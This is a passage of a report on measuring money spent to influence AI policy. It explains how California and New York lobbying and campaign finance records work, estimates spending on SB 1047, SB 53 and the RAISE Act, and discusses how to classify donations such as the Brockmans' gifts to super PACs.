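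That total adds money an organisation received to money that funders gave out. If the institute later passed some of what it received to groups already in the summaries, that money is counted twice. Roytburg describes the total as covering efforts "to study or mitigate" AI's risks, so it also includes technical research. If the whole $1 billion had the same mix as Tallinn's 2025 grants, between $50 million and $400 million would count as political, spread over many years. Nobody has shown that the mix is the same, and Coefficient's recent giving has gone mostly to technical work.

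Sacks went further and called it "propaganda money". His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI. The poll doesn't show what caused the difference. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction risks that these donors talk about. If that is right, the donors didn't create most of the distrust.

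The largest published figure is much less useful. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that wants federal law to override state AI rules, adds $5.9 billion already given to $37.8 billion pledged. Pledges make up 86 percent of the total and include promises by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Of the money already given, $3.9 billion is Coefficient's grants to all the causes it funds, including malaria and farm animals.

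The group also counts $611 million in political donations, almost all to Democrats. The donors it counts include Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. A donor's lifetime support for a party isn't spending on AI safety rules, so the $611 million isn't an estimate of the safety-aligned side's election spending.

Other critics allege coordination more directly. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" by PACs, philanthropies and research groups to build public support for slowing AI. In a Washington Post report republished by Newstalk ZB, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said his opponents had spent a decade building a network of think tanks and policy organisations.

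There is good evidence that a few donors supply a large part of the money. Tallinn's fund acknowledges the problem indirectly, since it created its matching pledges partly to bring in other donors and make recipients more independent. There is less evidence that the donors direct what the groups say. Twelve evaluators, three of them anonymous, worked on the 2025 round, in three separate panels. One panel recommended $504,000 for Encode while another recommended $12,000, which doesn't look like a single plan. (The panels could see one another's views, though, so a low figure may only mean that someone else was already paying.)

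General support also leaves recipients free to decide how to use the money. A funder can still shape a field without giving instructions, by choosing groups that already agree with it. Weiss-Blatt calls the result "top down", while Adelstein calls it "fragmented". The grant records are compatible with both descriptions. Proving coordination would take further evidence, such as joint plans, shared scripts or grant agreements that require particular campaigns.

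Funders and grantees mostly dispute the motive rather than the sums. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and expected large benefits from the technology. In the report that Newstalk ZB republished, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called the industry's super PAC a sign of desperation after the failed attempt to block state AI laws. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name, and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern.

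### Applying the same test to companies

If a safety funder's technical grants count as political spending, a company's research on the benefits or safety of its own products should count too. AI companies' research budgets would then be far larger than every other number in the comparison. Excluding technical research on both sides avoids this problem.

The sorting table's low estimate works reasonably well for companies, because most of it comes from their lobbying reports. The high estimate doesn't work well for them because it also includes policy research, the $3.2 million row in the table. The equivalent company figure can't be calculated from a list like Meta's, which names think tanks but gives no amounts.

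Spending to educate the public is easier to compare. TechNet's $25 million campaign budget is almost twice the high estimate for all of Tallinn's 2025 grants, though the budget may cover several years. Anyone who counts the Tarbell Center's journalism training as influence also has to count TechNet's ads.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will make this sorting harder. It plans to give about $1 billion across all causes in 2026, including grants on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Although its wealth comes from an AI company, a grant for testing dangerous models is still technical research, and a grant to a group that campaigns on AI law should be counted toward the side that group supports.

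Far more money of this kind is likely to follow. The stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Semafor cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. This wealth will be available to give away over many years, so a compiler should count only the money that has been granted.

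For now, differences in disclosure distort the comparison. Tallinn's fund publishes 88 grant entries with amounts, while Meta publishes only names. A count based on public records will therefore show more research and education money on the safety-aligned side, even if companies spend more. The fairest presentation gives low and high estimates for the safety-aligned funders, but only a low estimate for the companies, with their high estimate marked as unknown.

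## Reading California's lobbying and campaign records

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, nearly all of it on a campaign against two bills that would have made technology companies help finance journalism. According to CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, no organisation had reported spending more in a quarter for a decade. The total could be mistaken for spending on SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI systems test them for harm, because the Legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in the same quarter. California's records show more than federal ones about what lobbying money pays for, but they don't show how much went to any one bill.

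### What employers of lobbyists report

A company that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm files Form 635 every quarter, even if it has no activity to report. The rules are in *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), a manual from the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance and lobbying regulator. Reports are due at the end of the month after the quarter, so the report for July to September is due by 31 October.

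The form lists each bill the employer "actively lobbied", meaning someone contacted an official to influence the bill or was instructed to. Employers should leave out bills they only monitored and bills that died before the quarter began. The form then gives totals for in-house lobbyists, lobbying firms, "activity expenses" such as meals for officials, and other payments to influence government decisions. In the manual's sample, an association that lobbied on five bills and one regulation reports $116,556.96 for all six combined. The form has no space for an employer's position on a bill or the amount it spent on each one.

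A listed bill doesn't prove that the employer had a position on it. Anthropic paid a lobbyist to work on data-centre legislation in 2026, but a spokesperson told CalMatters (2026) that the company neither supported nor opposed any specific California bill.

California's records are most useful in the category for other payments. It covers ads and grassroots campaigns that urge the public to contact state officials, which a company using the standard method can leave out of its federal lobbying total. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying* (2016) explains that private filers must name anyone they paid $2,500 or more in a quarter and give a code for the payment's main purpose, such as A for advertising or R for research. A group with no lobbyist must still file for any quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence state decisions. If Build American AI paid for ads asking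 Californians to call their legislators about a state bill, the cost should appear in these records, though the cost of ads about a bill in Congress would not.

### What campaign committees report

California lets companies give directly to state candidates, within limits. Independent committees can accept unlimited sums. Their regular campaign statement, Form 460, shows contributions, spending and cash on hand. In the last 90 days before an election, a committee must report independent spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Committees formed mainly for one candidate or ballot measure must also report contributions of that size within 24 hours, so voters can often see these committees' late donors before election day.

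Large donors file their own reports too, so a gift from Meta to a committee can appear in both Meta's report and the committee's. Anyone totaling the spending should count it only once.

Ballot measure committees can also accept unlimited contributions, including from companies. Their ads must name the three largest contributors of $50,000 or more, and the regulator posts the top ten contributors to committees that raise at least $1 million. A nonprofit that puts more than $50,000 a year into California campaigns generally has to identify some of its own donors, which it wouldn't have to do after giving to a federal super PAC.

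Some of these rules may change. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *May 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists bills that would ban employers of lobbyists from "astroturfing" (passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one) and would require fuller disclosure of large expenditures.

### Searching Cal-Access

Cal-Access, the Secretary of State's public database, is organised by filer, so finding everyone who lobbied on a bill requires the database's raw data or a site that processes it, such as California Target Book, a guide to state politics.

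1. **Get positions from the Legislature's bill analyses.** These list supporters and opponents, which the lobbying forms don't.
2. **Look up each organisation under every version of its name.** IBM's own report misspells "Corporation", and TechEquity, which favours AI regulation, files as both TechEquity Action and TechEquity Collaborative.
3. **Search for the bill's number without its prefix.** Meta's report for the second quarter of 2024 gives "SB" once and then a string of numbers, so a search for "SB 1047" would miss it. Workday listed two Assembly bills as Senate bills.
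4. **Check the session.** Bill numbers repeat from one session to the next, and California Target Book's *SB 892* warns that filings don't say which session they mean. Old lists also linger. TechEquity Collaborative's report for early 2025 repeats its list from the previous summer, including SB 1047, which had been dead for months.
5. **Take the amount for the quarter, not the cumulative one.** The cumulative column starts in January of the odd-numbered year. Amazon paid the firm Pinnacle Advocacy $34,500 in the third quarter of 2024, but the column beside it reads $281,500.
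6. **Use the employer's report for its total**, as with federal lobbying. Adding the report of a trade association or coalition that the company pays can also count money twice.
7. **Check for a Form 690**, which amends an earlier report.

### SB 1047

California Target Book's page covers filings that mention SB 892, a 2024 bill on the state's purchases of automated decision systems. In the third quarter, 11 employers on the page also listed SB 1047, either in their own reports or through a lobbying firm. They were Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Pearson, RELX, Socure, Thomson Reuters, Workday, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechEquity Collaborative. Meta had listed SB 1047 in each of the first two quarters. The page omits anyone who lobbied on SB 1047 but not SB 892, so the full SB 1047 list is longer.

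For six of the 11, the page also shows a fee to a lobbying firm that worked on SB 1047.

| Employer | Fee, July to September 2024 | Bills on the firm's list | Equal share for SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | $42,000 | 10 | $4,200 |
| Amazon | $34,500 | 6 | $5,750 |
| IBM | $28,000 | 3 | $9,333 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | $15,000 | 5 | $3,000 |
| Socure | $15,000 | 11 | $1,364 |
| Thomson Reuters | $8,000 | 19 | $421 |
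| **Sum** | **$142,500** | | **$24,068** |

The higher sum would be accurate if the firms had worked on nothing else, but their own lists show other work. The lower one depends on every bill having taken equal effort, which is probably wrong too. For example, IBM's firm contacted the governor's office only about SB 1047, so that bill may well have taken more than a third of the firm's time. Neither sum includes in-house lobbyists or advertising.

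Google's $10.7 million in lobbying spending included $7 million paid to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and $2.75 million paid to the California Taxpayers Association. Together, the two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran ads against the journalism bills. Google's payments to them left about $950,000 for everything else it lobbied on, including SB 1047, so that amount is a rough ceiling on its spending on the bill. The ceiling could be slightly higher if the first association, which listed SB 1047 among 25 bills, used some of Google's money on it.

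A later CalMatters analysis, published in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), omits this breakdown. It says that Google spent $10 million in 2024 "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism", so a reader could easily assume that AI accounted for half of the total.

OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. The company reported spending nearly $140,000 on state lobbying for the whole year, so that is the most it could have reported for SB 1047.

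On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. None of them appears in that quarter's SB 892 filings, but they may still have spent money on SB 1047. Their own Form 635s, or those of their lobbying arms, would give their totals. TechEquity Collaborative listed SB 1047 along with more than 40 other bills. TechEquity Action paid a lobbying firm $24,000 that quarter but didn't list SB 1047, so that fee shouldn't count toward spending on the bill.

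Some support doesn't appear in the records because it cost too little or came from people who didn't qualify as lobbyists. Anthropic wrote to the governor about SB 1047 but reported no lobbying expenses in California until 2025. Counting the organisations on each side doesn't measure spending either. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cites a tally in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, but that tally counts a company with a large advertising budget the same as a mayor who signed a letter.

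### SB 53

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and its supporters included Anthropic.

The companies' totals for 2025 set upper limits on what they reported spending on the bill.

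| Company | State lobbying in 2025, all subjects |
|---|---|
| Meta | at least $4.6 million |
| Google | more than $3.5 million |
| Amazon | more than $1.7 million |
| Anthropic | more than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | more than $155,000 |

Anthropic outspent OpenAI but spent less than a twentieth of what Meta did. TechEquity spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy, about as much as Anthropic spent on lobbying. The grants the bill's sponsors received that year, such as Jaan Tallinn's to Encode and the Secure AI Project, can't substitute for lobbying totals because the grants also paid for work outside California.

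The reports for July to September 2025 show who listed SB 53 while the Legislature was voting on it. They don't show how much Meta or Google spent on it, since other AI bills were moving at the same time. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) found that both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year and that both listed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The reported totals are large enough for that to be true, but they can't confirm it because they cover whole quarters.

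A rare disclosure from 2026 shows how far a lobbying total can overstate spending on one subject. The utility PG&E spent $2.86 million on state lobbying between April and June, and CalMatters counted it as the biggest spender among the groups lobbying on data-centre bills. PG&E said that less than 5 percent of the money, or under $143,000, concerned data centres. If that is right, the total overstates its spending on them by a factor of more than 20. However, PG&E had a reason to give a low figure, and nobody outside the company can check it.

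### Meta's committee and other technology money

Meta put $20 million into its own committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, in July 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra. Meta said the money would help elect state candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". Meta also put $45 million into American Technology Excellence Project, but that committee funds groups in other states, so only the $20 million belongs in a California total. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) instead describes the full $65 million in these two committees, Meta's largest, as money for candidates who support the industry in California.

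Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to a second committee, California Leads, whose only other funder is the venture capital firm SV Angel. Longtime Newsom adviser Nathan Click helps run it, according to Simple News Channel's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026). The committee raised more than $10 million and still had over $9.5 million at the end of 2025, so it had spent little by then. Meta's total contributions for the year, just over $25 million to 44 committees, already include its $5 million. Adding California Leads' receipts to the two companies' own totals would count $10 million twice.

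The two committees' campaign statements for January to June 2026, due on 31 July, show how much they spent around the June primary. Their independent expenditure reports name the candidates. These filings are better evidence than general descriptions such as KQED's, which says that venture capitalists, AI executives and tech billionaires put "tens of millions of dollars" into the state's primaries. That amount covers federal as well as state races and donors with many different aims.

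Much of the technology money around the 2026 ballot went to issues other than AI. A group that includes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin had collected $35 million by February, $2 million of it from Chris Larsen. The group gave millions to a housing bond and an initiative to speed up permits, and it had not yet taken a formal position on a proposed wealth tax. None of this money belongs in an AI total, even though some of the donors made their money in technology.

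At least one group of campaigners proposed an AI measure. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* argues that the companies building the most advanced AI should bear the cost of the jobs it displaces. Proponents can file an initiative with the state for a small fee, long before they pay anyone to collect signatures, so its text isn't evidence of spending. A compiler should list the measure with the amount blank until a committee reports contributions or spending for it.

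### Two estimates for 2025

CalMatters calculated that AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into influencing California politics in 2025. Wu (2025) reported in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* that technology companies had spent at least $2.5 million lobbying in Sacramento. The two figures are compatible, although the first is more than 15 times the second.

| | CalMatters | Wu |
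|---|---|---|
| Period | All of 2025 | January to June 2025 |
| Money | Campaign gifts, lobbying and behested payments | Lobbying |
| Companies | AI and cryptocurrency | Technology |

Most of the difference is campaign money. The $20 million for Meta's committee and the $10 million that Meta and Google gave California Leads make up more than three-quarters of CalMatters' total. The lobbying amounts in CalMatters' article add up to about $9 million. If Wu counted roughly the same companies, they spent about $2.5 million in the first half of the year and $6.5 million in the second, which fits the late jump the Daily Journal found.

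Companies spent much less on behested payments, which they make to nonprofits at an official's request. Meta made 34 of them, totaling $1.245 million. Google made one, for $10,000, at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. With all of these payments included, the amounts in the article add up to more than $40 million, so CalMatters may have left some of them out of its headline total.

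Summaries can add to the confusion between lobbying and campaign contributions. CalMatters' *Big Tech spends big in California* (2026), a newsletter version of the same analysis, says the crypto exchange Coinbase spent $200,000 on lobbying, "including $60,000 to the California Democratic Party". The full article lists the $60,000 as a campaign contribution, separate from the lobbying.

Both estimates count companies' lobbying on every subject, not just AI. CalMatters' total also includes crypto firms, though removing Coinbase would lower it by only about $450,000. Based on its $39 million figure for technology, CalMatters ranked the industry alongside oil and gas as the state's top spenders. But fossil fuel companies spent nearly all their money on lobbying, almost $34 million, compared with technology's $9 million. Most of the technology money went to committees preparing for the 2026 elections.

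## Reading New York's records and those of other states

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but much of the lobbying came afterwards, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. State records cover lobbying both before and after passage. They list the bill, the officials lobbyists contacted and, in some cases, an advocacy group's funders, but not whether a lobbyist wanted the bill to pass.

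### What New York requires

Lobbyists and their clients report to the state's Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government.

| Document | Who files it | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Lobbyists | Every two years | The client and the lobbying they expect to do |
| Bimonthly report | Lobbyists, including organisations that lobby for themselves | 15 days after each two-month period | Bills, officials contacted, pay and expenses |
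| Semi-annual report | Clients | 15 July and 15 January | The same details for all of a client's lobbyists |

A registration is weak evidence because it is a "forward-looking document", according to the state's description of its *Lobbyist Statement of Registration* data. The bimonthly reports are better because they cover lobbying that has already happened. The law, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists* (2022), requires lobbyists who expect more than $5,000 a year in pay and expenses to list the bill numbers and the person, organisation or legislative body they lobbied. They report their total pay from each client without breaking it down by bill. But for any expense above $75, they must say whom they paid and why, which can sometimes connect an ad to a bill.

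Clients' reports include the fees that their lobbyists have already reported (New York State Senate, *Semi-annual reports*, 2022). A company's total should therefore come from its own reports, as with federal and California records.

New York's rules prevent two other kinds of double counting. When one lobbying firm hires another, each reports only the pay for its own work, according to the state regulation *Reportable Lobbying Activity*. An informal coalition with a president or treasurer files its own reports, and its members leave their contributions to the coalition out of their own reports. If the coalition has no such officer, the members report their contributions and the coalition files nothing.

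### Funders and advertising

Some groups must also disclose who pays for their lobbying. If a group spends more than $15,000 a year on lobbying, and New York lobbying makes up at least 3 percent of its total spending, it must name every source that gave more than $2,500 towards the lobbying and report the amount.

This goes further than federal lobbying law, but the exemptions are broad. Membership dues don't count. Charities are exempt, and so are some 501(c)(4)s in fields such as civil rights, where naming donors could expose them to harassment. The 3 percent test also favours large national groups. A group that spent $50 million a year could spend almost $1.5 million of it on lobbying in New York without naming any donors.

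American Innovators Network, the startup lobby that Andreessen Horowitz backs, is an obvious group to check. If it meets both tests, its reports should show what the firm gave towards the group's New York lobbying, unless the firm paid the money as dues.

Ads that urge people to contact officials count as "grassroots lobbying". Under the regulation, which Justia reproduces, an ad must meet three conditions:

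1. It refers to a government action, such as a bill.
2. It takes a clear position on that action.
3. It includes a call to action.

An ad meets the third condition if it includes an official's phone number or a link to a petition, even if it doesn't tell anyone to use it. Burns (2026) warns in *Grassroots Lobbying in New York* that a group can meet the test by accident with a press release or a page on its website. A group must report the cost of these ads once its lobbying of all kinds passes $5,000 in a year. The rule doesn't cover an ad that attacks a bill but gives viewers no way to act on it.

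### Who lobbied on the RAISE Act

The commission has a public search page, and its filings since 2019 are also available to download. Reinvent Albany's *Ethics Commission Publishes Trove of NYS Lobbying Filings* notes that the bimonthly reports are the largest dataset on the state's open data site. To find the lobbying on this bill:

1. **Search for both bill numbers.** The Assembly version was A6453 and the Senate version was S6953. A lobbyist may list only one.
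2. **Download the reports for all of 2025.** Stopping at the June vote would leave out half the year.
3. **Separate the reports that list the governor's office.** These show who lobbied Hochul or her staff.
4. **Find each group's position elsewhere.** Letters and public statements give it, but the state's forms don't.

News reports and the groups' own statements identify many of the names to expect.

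| Group | Position on the bill the legislature passed | What is known about the money |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | Against | More than $250,000 in lobbying contracts, plus ads |
| AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities | Against | $17,000 to $25,000 in ads |
| NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and Tech:NYC | Against | Their reports combine all their New York lobbying |
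| Alphabet and Meta | Not stated on the forms | Their reports combine all their New York lobbying |
| Anthropic | Not stated on the forms | Reports begin after it registered in July 2025 |
| The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether | For | Reportable if they spent more than $5,000 |

Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on "bills like the RAISE Act", which doesn't show how much they spent on the RAISE Act itself. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, so its first reports come from the months when the bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

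The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether organised a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents who supported the bill. Other supporters included AI safety groups, labour groups, startups and some investors. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of 79 letters to legislators about the bill were in favour, though that count doesn't measure spending.

### How much of the money concerned the bill

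The most detailed public figures are for American Innovators Network and come from Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025). State records showed that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year. It had also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads about this and other New York bills.

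Only the Google ads can be tied to the RAISE Act alone, so the low estimate is about $60,000. The high estimate is about $380,000, which assumes that all the contracts and Facebook ads concerned the bill and that the group paid for the ads separately. The second assumption may be wrong because one contract, with the firm J Strategies, included "grassroots mobilization" through social media and online petitions, so some of the ad money may already be counted in the $250,000. Transformer's total for the group's campaign against AI regulation in the state was at least $300,000.

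A contract also shows what a client has agreed to pay, while the bimonthly reports show what the lobbyist was paid or owed. Those reports could narrow the range for the ads too. Some of the Facebook ads supplied a form letter to send to the governor's office. If those ads took a position on the bill, they were grassroots lobbying, and the group should have itemised their cost.

Later coverage makes it easy to count the same ads twice. The San Francisco Public Press, citing Transformer, mentions more than $100,000 of digital ads in a sentence about the weeks before Hochul's December deadline, but Transformer's figures were for ads that had run by early October. Any later ads and the text messages that the group sent New Yorkers late in the year would be additional costs.

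In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) used Meta's ad archive to estimate that the AI Alliance spent $17,000 to $25,000 on ads in roughly the last month before the signing. Adding the Google ads brings the total for advertising that clearly concerned the RAISE Act to about $77,000 to $85,000. All of these sums are tiny compared with the record $384.8 million that the state's lobbying industry earned in 2025, according to Mann (2026) in *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year*.

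### The months when the governor had the bill

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. The governor then signs it on the understanding that legislators will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on 11 December that Hochul's office had proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language nearly identical to California's SB 53. She signed the original on 19 December, and the sponsors introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which the firm later updated.

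State filings cover lobbying during this period. The legal definition of lobbying on the New York State Senate website includes attempts to influence the governor's "approval or disapproval" of legislation. It also includes attempts to influence the "intended introduction" of a bill, so it applies to lobbying on an amendment that legislators haven't introduced yet.

| Lobbying in 2025 | Bimonthly report due |
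|---|---|
| July and August | 15 September |
| September and October | 15 November |
| November and December | 15 January 2026 |

The last of these reports, covering the most important weeks, wasn't due until almost a month after Hochul signed. It may also be hard to find, because the amendment had no number in December and a lobbyist might have listed the original bill or only a general subject such as "artificial intelligence". From January, the amendment had its own number, so a search for A6453 alone could miss lobbying on it.

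The filings also can't show what anyone asked for. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A report may show that a company's lobbyist contacted the governor's office about the bill, but not whether the lobbyist requested that change. The negotiations between Hochul and the sponsors were private. The evidence that industry influenced them comes mainly from interviews. Senator Andrew Gounardes, for example, told the San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community".

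Campaign donations to Hochul appear in state campaign finance records, and the lobbying rules exclude them, so adding lobbying and campaign finance totals shouldn't count them twice. While the RAISE Act was on her desk, Alex Bores co-hosted a fundraiser attended by AI experts and engineers that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. She later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, a Leading the Future donor, and Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC. Neither set of records would show whether a donor gave because of the bill.

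### New York beside California

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Names the bill | Yes | Yes |
| States the lobbyist's position | No | No |
| Gives an amount for each bill | No | No |
| Names an advocacy group's funders | Yes, for larger lobbying efforts, with exemptions | Some, if a nonprofit puts more than $50,000 a year into campaigns |
| Frequency of lobbying reports | Every two months for lobbyists, twice a year for clients | Quarterly |

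A New York bill would make lobbyists report whether they supported or opposed each measure, with or without changes. It passed only the Senate in 2026, according to the *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy Bills* (2026) by Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government. Opponents argue that positions are too complicated to report and that the rule would be too hard to enforce. The group replies in its *Memo of Support* (2026) that Montana, Colorado, Wisconsin and Nebraska already have such a rule.

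Lobbying on the RAISE Act partly supports the opponents' argument, because Tech:NYC lobbied against the bill and then praised the version that Hochul signed. But the proposed form has an option for opposition "with proposed amendments", and lobbyists would report again every two months, so a change of position would show up between reports. Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) includes examples from Colorado, where the categories include "amending" and "monitoring". A researcher studying an AI bill in Colorado could use official records to sort much of the lobbying by side.

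### Why the fight over Bores is in federal records

Bores sponsored a state law, but in 2026 he ran for the US House of Representatives. Groups that advertise for or against a congressional candidate report to the FEC, even when the ads are about a state bill. If he had run for re-election to the Assembly, the spending would have been in New York's campaign records.

Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against him, more than 20 times the high estimate for American Innovators Network's campaign. Someone who searched only New York's records for money connected to the RAISE Act would miss this spending. But not all of it should be counted as spending on the act. Bond and McDaniel report that one early ad attacked laws like RAISE, but that Micah Lasher, who won the primary, had also co-sponsored the act and didn't face the same attacks.

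### State races outside New York and California

Much of the money spent on races for governor or a state legislature never appears in the FEC's candidate spending data.

| State | Group | Known amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Forge the Future, for Meta | $1.37 million | Gift, February 2026 |
| Illinois | Making Our Tomorrow, for Meta | About $286,000 | Spending, March 2026 |
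| Florida | American Mission Florida, for Leading the Future | $3 million | Gift, January to March 2026 |
| Tennessee | Public First, for Marsha Blackburn | Six figures | Issue ad |
| Arizona and seven others | Build American AI, for 16 legislators | Not disclosed | Issue ads |

The Texas and Illinois amounts come from dated entries in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta's gift to Forge the Future is dated 23 February, eight days before the Texas primary. Making Our Tomorrow reported spending on ads, mailings and voter contact in four Illinois races, in five filings between 5 and 16 March. The entries for the two states total about $1.66 million, while the tracker gives Meta's total spending as $1.9 million. The tracker also seems to treat the Texas gift as money already spent. Forge the Future's reports to the Texas Ethics Commission would show whether the group had spent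 it.

Those reports should also name the entity that made the gift. If it was American Technology Excellence Project, the umbrella group that Meta funds, the $1.37 million is part of the $45 million Meta had already given that group, so a total of Meta's contributions should not count it again.

In Florida, Leading the Future funded a PAC that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor, according to Bond and McDaniel. The PAC was probably American Mission Florida, and the state's campaign finance records should confirm this. *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (Soule, 2026) describes a race in which AI was a source of money and, because of the debate over data centres, also an issue. The money for Donalds may therefore have had more than one aim.

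Build American AI ran issue ads supporting Republican legislators in eight states, including Arizona. The amount spent in Arizona should stay blank until it can be found in a filing or an ad archive. Public First, on the safety-aligned side, used the same method in Tennessee, where it endorsed Senator Marsha Blackburn for governor and ran an issue ad for her.

### What a federal-only total misses

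*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) gives Tech Influence Watch's national figures of $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent by mid-August. Both figures cover federal races, but readers could easily take them for state totals because of the headline.

The known amounts in the table above add up to about $4.7 million, plus the Tennessee ad. Even if the groups had spent all of it by August, it would have added only about 9 percent to the $55.5 million. The true percentage is probably higher, since these amounts leave out California, the undisclosed issue ads and anything Meta's committees spent in these states after June.

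The omission is much larger for money raised. The federal figure of $107 million almost certainly excludes the $65 million that Meta put into its two biggest state-level committees, because nearly all of the federal figure comes from the receipts of the Leading the Future and Public First super PACs. Adding Meta's money would bring the total to $172 million, so a federal-only count leaves out 38 percent of it. The $3 million for Florida is already in the federal figure.

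## Judging whether a personal donation is about AI policy

In September 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. FEC records list each donor's name, employer and occupation, the date and the amount, but not the reason for the gift. Wealthy people give for reasons including party loyalty, friendship and access to officials. If the MAGA Inc. gift counts as AI policy money, it adds a third to the $75.9 million that Leading the Future's super PACs received from outside donors.

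### From clear cases to unclear ones

| Gift | Amount | What the recipient does | AI policy money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei to Public First | $1 million | Backs candidates who want AI safeguards | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to Leading the Future | $50 million | Backs candidates who want lighter AI rules | Yes |
| The Brockmans to Leading the Future | $25 million | The same | Yes |
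| Anthropic employees to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener | Over $296,000 | Candidates who wrote state AI safety laws | Probably |
| The Brockmans to MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Supports Trump | Disputed |
| Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, to the Senate Leadership Fund | $250,000 | Supports Republicans | Unclear |
| Reed Hastings, an Anthropic board member, to Future Forward | $1 million | Supported Kamala Harris | Almost certainly not |

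The gifts to Public First and Leading the Future are easy to classify because both groups exist to influence AI policy.

These gifts count even if the donor later dislikes how the group spends them. Brockman said in a May 2026 interview that he didn't agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions, according to Stan. Yildirim quotes a June message in which he told OpenAI staff that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship". But the super PAC already had his $25 million and could spend it as it liked.

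Gifts to candidates are harder to classify because candidates take positions on many issues. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 directly to campaigns by the end of March 2026. Bores received $186,000 of it and Wiener more than $110,000. A low estimate of donations about AI policy could include only the gifts to those two candidates, about a third of the total, while a high estimate could include the full $880,000. Even the low estimate may include gifts from a few San Francisco employees who like Wiener for reasons unrelated to AI.

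### The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc.

Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025. The Brockmans gave almost a quarter of that, and the operator of the Crypto.com exchange gave $20 million. The super PAC pools its money, so nobody can trace the Brockmans' share to a particular ad or AI bill.

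Brockman has explained the gift in terms of AI. He told Wired that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. He described making AI benefit everyone as "the most important thing". He also wrote on X in late 2025 that supporting AI doesn't mean opposing regulation, in a post quoted in Chinese by 金融界's *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026).

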